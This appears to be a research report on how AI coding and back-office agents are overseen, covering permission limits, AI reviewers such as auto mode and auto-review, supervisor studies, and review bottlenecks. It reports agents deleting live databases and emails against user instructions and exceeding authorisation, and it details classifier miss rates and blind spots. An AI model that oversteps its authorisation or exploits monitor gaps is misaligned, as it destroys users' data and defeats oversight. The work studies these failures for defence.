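Staged changes limit how much an agent can damage before someone checks, but they often miss isolated errors. The agent first works on a copy, then on a small part of the live data, and only then on the rest. Suppose the shop has 4,000 addresses to correct and the developer carefully checks the first 100. If the script gets 5% of addresses wrong, the first 100 will almost certainly include at least one error. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the first 100 will include an error only about 10% of the time, but the whole batch would contain only about four wrong addresses.

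With delayed deletion, the system hides a record when the agent deletes it and permanently removes it later. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice a wrong deletion. If there is a 10% chance each day that someone notices a wrongly deleted record, a seven-day delay would save 52% of such records and a 30-day delay 96%. The delay offers no protection if the agent can empty the trash itself, and it is unsuitable for data the shop has promised to erase at once.

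Permissions limit which mistakes an agent can make. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted PocketOS's database. Expiry dates limit access that would otherwise outlast the reason for granting it. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which a permission had spread beyond its original purpose. Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. But an expiry date doesn't prevent misuse while a permission is valid, and even a one-hour permission leaves enough time for a nine-second deletion. Giving the agent its own identity instead of a person's also helps, because the agent then doesn't inherit powers that were meant to be used with that person's judgement.

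All these measures have to exist before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues argue that an undo button can't be added later, because undoing an action depends on what it left intact. They also find that most controls let a user either hand over a job or shut the agent down, with little in between. Separate limits on deleting, sending and spending would fill part of that gap, and automated approval could fill more.

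### Settings or a better model?

Wang and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends less on the model's competence than on how the agent is set up: how much it does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the result. They add that a more capable model alone may not solve such failures.

Each of the four incidents needed both a bad decision by the model and a setting that allowed the damage, so fixing either would probably have prevented the harm. A model that respected Lemkin's freeze would have left his database alone under the same settings. A more careful model might have checked what the PocketOS token allowed, or asked before deleting hundreds of emails even without Yue's instruction in view.

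The collection can't show whether the model or the settings matter more, because it contains only failures and so leaves out the times a good model behaved well under bad settings. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the same model on the same task under different settings, although they recommend that others do. They argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of failure instead of preventing it, because all 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy. But a mode could still be far rarer at one level than at the other.

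The replies from companies are also weak evidence. Replit announced changes to its databases and product, not a better model. This may mean that it saw the settings as the cause, or only that it could start changing them over a weekend. Amazon blames permissions for the Kiro outage, but it sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings instead of the agent. After reports of later outages in its online store, it gave a similar explanation for the one case that involved AI tools, saying that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. If Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage is right, it supports Wang and colleagues, because the same permission would be dangerous for anyone to have. But deleting the environment was still a decision, and an experienced engineer might not have made it.

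Whether a separate backup or a better model helps more depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a shop runs 1,000 jobs a month, and one of them deletes live data that takes 300 hours to rebuild without a usable backup. Restoring the data from a separate backup would take three hours. A better model that made the mistake a tenth as often would still leave an average of 30 hours of rebuilding a month.

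| Expected loss per month | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Backups the agent can delete | 300 hours | 30 hours |
| Separate backups | 3 hours | 0.3 hours |

In this example, separate backups alone cut the expected loss to 3 hours, while the better model alone cuts it only to 30 hours. If the better model made the mistake a thousandth as often as the original, it would help more than the backups. If the agent emailed customer records to a stranger instead of deleting them, the backups would not help, but the better model would still reduce the expected harm by 90%. Narrower permissions could prevent some disclosures, but an agent that emails customers must be able to send email.

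Settings also have the advantage of being easy to check. The shop can use its agent's credentials to try to delete a test backup, and learn within minutes whether the system refuses. Showing with 95% confidence that a model deletes data in fewer than one job in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a deletion, and even then the result applies only to situations like those in the trials. GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations suggest that a newer model may not be safer in this respect. The PocketOS agent was reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, a recent and capable model.

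But people may not check settings even when they can. The people who deployed these agents probably did not know that the token was too broad, the role misconfigured or the stop phrase missing from the list, and found out only from the damage. A large company can employ specialists to look for such gaps, but someone who connects an agent to her own inbox usually can't. Even Yue, an expert in AI alignment, didn't spot the problem in time. Individual users therefore depend more on how cautiously the model acts and on the developer's default settings.

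## Can permission systems and AI reviewers replace human approval?

Software increasingly handles routine approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made a second model, instead of the user, the default reviewer of riskier actions in Claude Code. OpenAI offers a similar option in its coding agent, Codex. Both companies argue that approval fatigue makes human review unreliable.

### Amazon's argument

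Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, makes this argument about human approval in general. In The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he says people are "not terribly consistent" and that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Brandwine attributes the failure to normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. For example, a new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones she becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to get worse in the same way, and quickly.

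His alternative is "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the particular step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record what an agent did on someone's behalf separately from what that person did. Amazon also restricts agents with fixed bans on destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions generated for each task.

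Accountability gives people a reason to set limits carefully, but it doesn't help with a danger they don't know about. At PocketOS, whoever deployed the agent would have been accountable for a token even though it wasn't obvious that the token could delete the database.

Google, Microsoft and IBM were discussing different subjects in the statements that The Next Web presents as agreement with Amazon. Google Cloud's Francis deSouza said that in cybersecurity, AI now leads the defence and people oversee it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella recommended that companies build their accumulated judgement into AI systems that improve with use, which is mainly a claim about how companies learn. IBM's position is the closest to Brandwine's. It wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development, and warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", presumably because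 a reviewer with little control takes the blame.

According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a costly failure involving advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is compatible with Brandwine's argument about repeated approvals, because a senior engineer studying one proposed change is doing a different job from someone answering hundreds of prompts.

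### Fixed limits and a second model's judgement

Software can replace an approval prompt by enforcing a fixed limit that applies regardless of what the agent proposes, or by having a second model judge each proposal.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the fixed limits in Codex. The operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, usually the current project folder, and network access is off by default. For its own staff, OpenAI allows network connections to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anoop Deoras of Amazon Web Services also favours sandboxes, where an agent can try things out and fail safely. He told Fortune (2026) that the scientists who build agents should correct them, and that consumers shouldn't be overwhelmed with that work.

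Fixed limits are predictable, but they can't express much of what people want. The online shop's developer can give her agent access to the customer table or deny it, but she can't easily write a permission that lets it change only the addresses of customers who have really moved. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, a 2026 study of the security rules that users write for Claude Code, reports an automated classifier's estimate that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of those rules, and describes that figure as too high. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't check.

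A second model can apply rules like these because it can read the request and the proposed action, but it will sometimes be wrong. In Claude Code, if a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewing model treats that as a reason to block deployment. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when the software summarises a long session, as Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to add a fixed rule instead.

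### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), and most interactive sessions on every plan now start in it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts actions.

| What the agent wants to do | What decides | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search files, or do something the user's own rules allow | Fixed rules allow it | Reading the invoice code |
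| Edit files inside the project | Fixed rules allow it | Changing the code that picks an address |
| Most other things, such as running commands or using outside services | A classifier | Running the address script on live records |

The classifier is itself a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. The classifier must work out what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

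By default, it blocks actions such as changing live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outsiders. A user can authorise many of these, but only with a specific request. Asking the agent to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise it to delete a batch of them. Similarly, asking it to fix the invoice bug should not be enough to let it run the address script on live records.

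When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. The user can look up the blocked action and approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

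The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 harmless actions, that is 850 false alarms instead of 40. Anthropic therefore accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. OpenAI made a similar choice for its AI code reviewer, reasoning that people bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most of auto mode's blocks may be mistakes. If ten actions in 10,000 were harmful, auto mode would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. The agent can usually find another way to do the harmless ones, but a user who learns that most blocks are mistakes may start to overrule them by habit.

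These results can't be compared directly with how well human approvers perform. Anthropic found the 52 actions partly because an employee had refused them, and the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. The rate at which users approved requests, 93% and later put at 97% by Anthropic, doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them, because a careful reviewer would approve just as many if nearly all requests were harmless.

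Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) directly compares human approval with auto mode. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits Brandwine's prediction.

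The gap is too large to be chance, but it probably overstates how careless people are in their own work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the prompts mattered. Participants in the Microsoft experiments knew they were looking for errors and caught about half, though they were judging finished answers. The study also didn't report how many harmless commands each side refused. It is good evidence that auto mode beats hurried approval, but it provides little evidence on whether auto mode beats a careful engineer working on her own database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

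For many users, though, the realistic alternative is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also depend on which sessions the systems flagged. If auto mode led them to flag more sessions without such harm, its percentage would fall even if it were no safer.

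*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an early version of auto mode, found much less favourable results. It used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions in a set of 253 that changed something. Many of the misses were file edits that auto mode, by design, doesn't send to its classifier. Anthropic exempts edits inside a project because people can review and reverse them later, so the 81% includes many actions that auto mode was never meant to stop.

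### Is the reviewer or the model doing the work?

Another test helps separate the better-tools claim from the better-models claim. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran each one ten times against several models, with and without a reviewer.

None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% with OpenAI's reviewer, which stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A reviewer therefore helps most when the agent itself is vulnerable. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, and a company's test of its rival needs checking by others. Willison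 accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking for approval, but wants more independent confirmation and would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

OpenAI's reviewer, called auto-review, relies more on the sandbox. The agent works freely inside it, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

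- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review
- 713 went beyond it with the reviewer's approval
- 4 met a refusal, after which the agent found a safer way
- 3 met a refusal and ended with a question to the user.

Manual approval would have required the user to answer 720 requests instead of three. Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. This figure is not directly comparable to auto mode's 89%, because the two companies used different cases. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models made better reviewers, but they warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

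### When an AI supervisor can step in once

Auto mode and auto-review mostly approve or reject actions. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether an AI supervisor can also correct an agent, and measured the effects of its corrections.

In a simulated back office for an online retailer, agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervisor saw the work so far and the pending action. It could let the action go ahead or replace it with another, but it could intervene only once per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail without its intervention.

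To score an intervention, the software restored the exact state before that step, carried out the supervisor's action and let the agent continue alone. It did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeded in four of five continuations with the intervention and one of five without it, the intervention scored +60 percentage points. A harmful intervention would get a negative score. Every intervention also carried a five-point penalty to represent the interruption.

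Five models supervised 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

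All five supervisors helped. The top two performed too similarly to rank, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ran below its highest reasoning setting. The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so their main difficulty was choosing an action that would make the run succeed.

The false alarms did no measurable harm, unlike the interruptions in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because these supervisors had to supply a specific action instead of a general warning. A wrong correction can still do damage. In a related test where models corrected failed runs afterwards, one model changed a refund amount, which cut the agent's success from three continuations in five to none.

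The mix of runs also inflates the supervisors' scores, since 71% were heading for failure. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agent almost never recovered from alone, so waiting would rarely have helped. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure and false alarms had no effect beyond the five-point penalty, Gemini's net score would fall to about +1.7 and GPT-6 Luna's would be slightly negative. False alarms therefore matter more as agents improve and fewer runs head for failure.

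A model that explains failures well may not be as good at preventing them. Of the four models that did both jobs, only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a clear gap. It gained 45.2 points when it corrected failed runs afterwards, but only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. During live supervision, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. A company choosing an AI supervisor should therefore test it on live work rather than judge it by its explanations.

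### Do agents and reviewers share blind spots?

A reviewer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, and adding more reviewers that share those mistakes doesn't help. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions and a reviewer misses 110. If a second reviewer also misses 11%, independently of the first, only about 12 get past both. But if the first reviewer missed 100 of the 110 because of a misunderstanding that the second shares, at least 100 get past both.

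Agents and reviewers could share errors because they learned from similar data or work from the same vague request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but interpreted the user's words as permitting more than they did, which is a mistake that agents often make too when they go beyond what the user authorised.

They can also lack the same information. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's tool calls, so it couldn't detect that the shop's agent had misread the order of the addresses. OpenAI's reviewer receives those results and can look things up, but it also receives the agent's messages to the user, which may pass on the agent's mistake.

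People miss some of the same dangerous commands as auto mode. In the tester study, testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers' approval to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

*ReplayRCA* offers only weak evidence that models share errors. All 13 models were unable to repair the same five of the 62 failures afterwards, though some failures combine several mistakes that no single action could fix. Pairs of models agreed 62% of the time on which step to correct, but the most popular step was usually a better choice than the others.

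The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggest the opposite. It had been the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so as a supervisor it was mostly correcting its own model's mistakes. Rescuing only the other 21 runs would have given it an average gain of at most 34 points. It gained 43.5, so it must also have improved some of its own model's runs. A second review by the same model can therefore catch errors that the model makes consistently, at least when it reasons at length before each irreversible action. Comparing each supervisor's gains on its own model's failures with its gains on other models' failures would show how much shared errors reduce the benefit of supervision.

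### What people still do

People set the limits for the agent and its reviewer. In Claude Code, users can list trusted services, ban particular actions, or require their approval for others.

Claude Code users also judge the plans it presents, rejecting 39% of them but only 3% of its requests for permission. Many of the plan rejections will be about preference instead of safety, but they suggest that people engage when a decision is rare and easy to understand.

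People also answer the questions that the reviewer escalates to them. These are few enough to read properly, but they don't include the actions that the reviewer should have escalated but approved, so someone has to audit its approvals. OpenAI tracks approvals, refusals and the cases where users overrule the reviewer, and has both people and AI systems search for the reviewer's weaknesses.

A small random sample will usually miss rare errors. The shop would do better to check every approved action that changed live records and use random checks only for problems it hasn't thought of. It could also plant harmful requests to test the reviewer, as the vendor did with the testers. Repeated testing doesn't fatigue a model, so the shop could run thousands of these tests whenever it changes the agent or the reviewer.

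## Does human review limit what organisations gain from agents?

Human review takes time as well as attention. If agents produce work faster than people can review it, review could limit how much the whole process delivers.

### How a queue forms

Suppose one person at the online shop reviews code for 30 hours a week and spends 20 minutes on each change, so she can review 90 changes a week. If agents double her colleagues' submissions from 90 changes a week to 180, the backlog grows by 90 changes a week and the wait for a review keeps getting longer. She can keep up only by halving her time per change to ten minutes. Otherwise, the shop has to find another reviewer, hand some reviews to software or let some changes through unreviewed.

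Waits grow as more changes arrive, even if the reviewer still has time to spare. In a simple model where changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to the end of the review is *s* / (1 − *u*), where *s* is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of her reviewing hours in which she is busy. With 40 changes a week, she is busy 44% of the time and a change takes 36 minutes on average. With 80 a week, she is busy 89% of the time and the average rises to three hours.

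A long queue doesn't prove that review limits what the shop gains, though, because faster or lighter review might lead to more merged changes without leading to more useful software.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main version of the code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief gave engineers a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged.

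Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably accounts for only part of this. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Most of this gain built up over months of use. Its exact size is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. The company is also a favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

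Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests submitted in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
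|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. We would expect this if each person can do only so much careful reviewing. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

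Waiting times also rose. Among merged pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours, then fell as more of them were merged without human review.

A shortage of reviewers explains one of the study's results less well. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The researchers see this as a sign of the bottleneck, but both kinds of pull request were competing for the same reviewers, so a general shortage should have delayed them about equally. The AI-authored changes may have been harder to judge or less urgent.

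Lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change stayed flat, and authors did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after merging AI-authored changes. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. But because the volume of pull requests tripled, this implies about five times as many unmerged pull requests. These measures would miss undetected defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

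The company therefore nearly doubled its output per developer while reducing human review per change. This is good evidence that careful review could not keep up, and it suggests that requiring it would have slowed the company down. How much is unknown, because the company never tried to keep review at its earlier level. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests a developer submitted by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Review can't directly explain this difference, because developers submit pull requests before anyone reviews them. Something about the older code or its technology probably limited the increase in older repositories.

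### More code, but not much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% among developers who had adopted every generation of tools up to autonomous agents. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

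The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly misleading. Autonomous agents contribute to the first figure but not the second, because the agents studied can't issue releases. The separate results for interactive agents, which a developer supervises as they work, give a cleaner comparison:

| What the researchers counted | Increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
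| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. In their model, each stage combines work from the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much, their best-fitting version multiplies the next stage's output by

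(0.75 / *A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 43% at the next stage and 25% at the one after. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, because people's effort would still be limited. These figures rest on an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

The model assumes that fixed human effort limits each stage, so its good fit can't show that this is the cause. It also counts design and coordination as human effort, along with review. Much of the decline comes before colleagues review the code. Lines of code rose more than eightfold while pull requests opened rose by 65%, perhaps partly because AI writes longer code. Review could explain some of the further drop from 65% to 20%, but so could teams' decisions about how often to release. Demirer and colleagues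 infer the bottleneck from the pattern of gains, whereas He and colleagues measured review directly, but at only one company.

Faster review would not remove every limit on what organisations gain from agents. The number of new apps on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores has risen, or at least stopped falling, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

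### Do developers save as much time as they think?

The bottleneck argument assumes that AI speeds up the work before review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes an early experiment in which 95 developers finished a short exercise 55% faster with GitHub Copilot. According to the paper, this became the most repeated figure in the literature, but studies of broader groups found smaller gains.

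A well-known METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), even found that AI slowed developers down. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

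The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so its estimate of speed is out of date. METR started a follow-up that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR (2026) considers even these estimates unreliable, largely because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger, since the missing people and tasks were probably those AI helps most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer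 productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

AI now probably saves experienced developers time, but METR's data can't show how much. The 2025 result still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up. A company that relies on developers' impressions might blame reviewers for the loss of time savings that AI never produced.

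### More agents, but a flat share of companies reporting profit

If agents make individuals faster but review uses up the time saved, companies should report higher individual productivity but little extra profit. Some evidence fits this pattern. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%, although 80% said AI had improved their own productivity.

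The two trends concern different groups. Use of agents stayed flat at 22% among smaller companies, which supplied nearly two thirds of the respondents, so the share scaling agents across the whole sample rose by only about five percentage points. Even if every newly scaling company had started to profit from AI, the share reporting a profit could hardly have risen from 37% to more than 42%. Many of these companies probably reported some profit from other uses of AI already, so a flat figure isn't very surprising. The figure also wouldn't change if a company's gain grew from small to moderate.

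Tinkoff and colleagues offer other explanations. One in five respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and companies may be slow to absorb change. Among the 6% of respondents who reported the largest benefits, nearly three quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The successful organisations were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. This counts somewhat against the idea that human review prevents profit, although well-managed companies may simply do more of everything. McKinsey sells advice on redesigning organisations, so it has an interest in attributing the benefits to redesign.

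### Do people improve the results at all?

Time spent on review is worthwhile only if people improve the results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). They did better than people working without AI.

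Results varied widely around the average. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81% and AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. More generally, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, perhaps because people could then tell when to rely on it. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

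*Collaborative Gym*, a study by Shao, Samuel and colleagues, suggests that human involvement can instead improve agents' results. It let people and agents work in a shared space on travel plans, data analysis and literature reviews, and either side could act or send a message at any time. Users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews. However, communication failures occurred in about two thirds of sessions with real users.

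These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies used different baselines. *Collaborative Gym* compared human-agent teams with an agent working alone, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared teams with whichever partner did better alone. If a person would have planned the best trip alone, a team could outperform the agent and still do worse than the person.

The type of task also differs. Most of the 106 experiments asked people to make a decision, such as whether a review was fake, but combinations of people and AI did relatively better when people had to create something. There is no single correct travel plan, and the traveller has information that the agent lacks, such as how early she is willing to get up. At the online shop, a developer may add more by explaining what customers need than by judging whether a line of code is correct.

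A reviewer's skill relative to the agent's matters most when the reviewer can only accept or change a finished answer. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an agent's wrong answers but also spoils 5% of the right ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, she raises that to 86%. If it is right 95% of the time, she lowers it to about 93%. She does more harm than good once the agent's error rate falls below about 9%, so a reviewer who was useful last year may make a better model's results worse. Mistaken objections often do less harm in code review, because they usually start a discussion instead of replacing the code.

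In *Collaborative Gym*, people could also act during the work. For example, a traveller who says early that she won't take a night flight can stop the agent from building a plan around one, which she would otherwise have to reject or repair at the end. But taking part requires communication, and many of the sessions had communication problems.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's agents. Repeating the comparison now would require giving the same tasks to people alone, current agents alone and both together. Anthropic's test comes close to this for one narrow job, catching dangerous commands. The human testers refused few of the commands that auto mode missed.

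Human reviewers can catch problems in scientific papers that AI reviewers miss, even when the AI reviewers do well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Yet a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that the human panel made. The overlap between AI reviewers' criticisms was 20.9%, compared with 3.4% between people's. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly, while replacing everyone could lose about half of the human criticisms. The study did not measure whether journals made better decisions.

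These reviewers wrote their own criticisms, whereas a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may simply accept it. A company could apply the same method to code by taking a random sample of the changes that now get only automated review and having people review them without seeing the software's comments. The faults that only people found would show what the company misses when changes get no human review.

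## What would still need a person if agents rarely made mistakes?

Most of the case for human review depends on agents getting things wrong. If they rarely did, checking their work would usually waste time, and reviewers who changed correct answers could make the results worse. But some reasons to involve people don't depend on agents making mistakes. An agent can carry out a request perfectly even if the request leaves out something important. Some decisions belong to particular people, even if someone or something else would decide better. And some researchers argue that nobody should build an agent that can escape human control, however capable it is.

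### When the request leaves something out

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight that gets her to Lisbon before a meeting on Tuesday morning. The agent finds one for €140 that lands at midnight on Monday, and one for €180 that lands at five in the afternoon. It books the cheaper one, as she asked. She is annoyed, because she would gladly have paid €40 more to avoid arriving at midnight. The agent carried out her request correctly, but she hadn't thought to mention that preference.

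An agent might learn this from her past bookings. But if her employer paid for those trips, they only show what she chooses when someone else is paying. Learning more about her also requires access to more of her personal information. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out that a personalised agent may need its user's calendar and contacts, which makes a privacy breach more damaging. They add that adapting to users can reinforce their existing biases.

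The agent could ask instead, which takes little effort if it knows what to ask. Say there are 20 details she might care about, such as baggage or the length of a stopover, and each has a 5% chance of changing her choice. If these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one detail would change her choice, so booking without asking will often disappoint her. But asking all 20 questions would produce only one useful answer on average, and she might prefer to book the flight herself. Agents also fail to ask useful questions, as the shopping tests by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues showed.

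Showing her both flights might work better, because she may recognise what she wants more easily than she can list it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, conformal prediction. The software produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate than letting the person choose freely.

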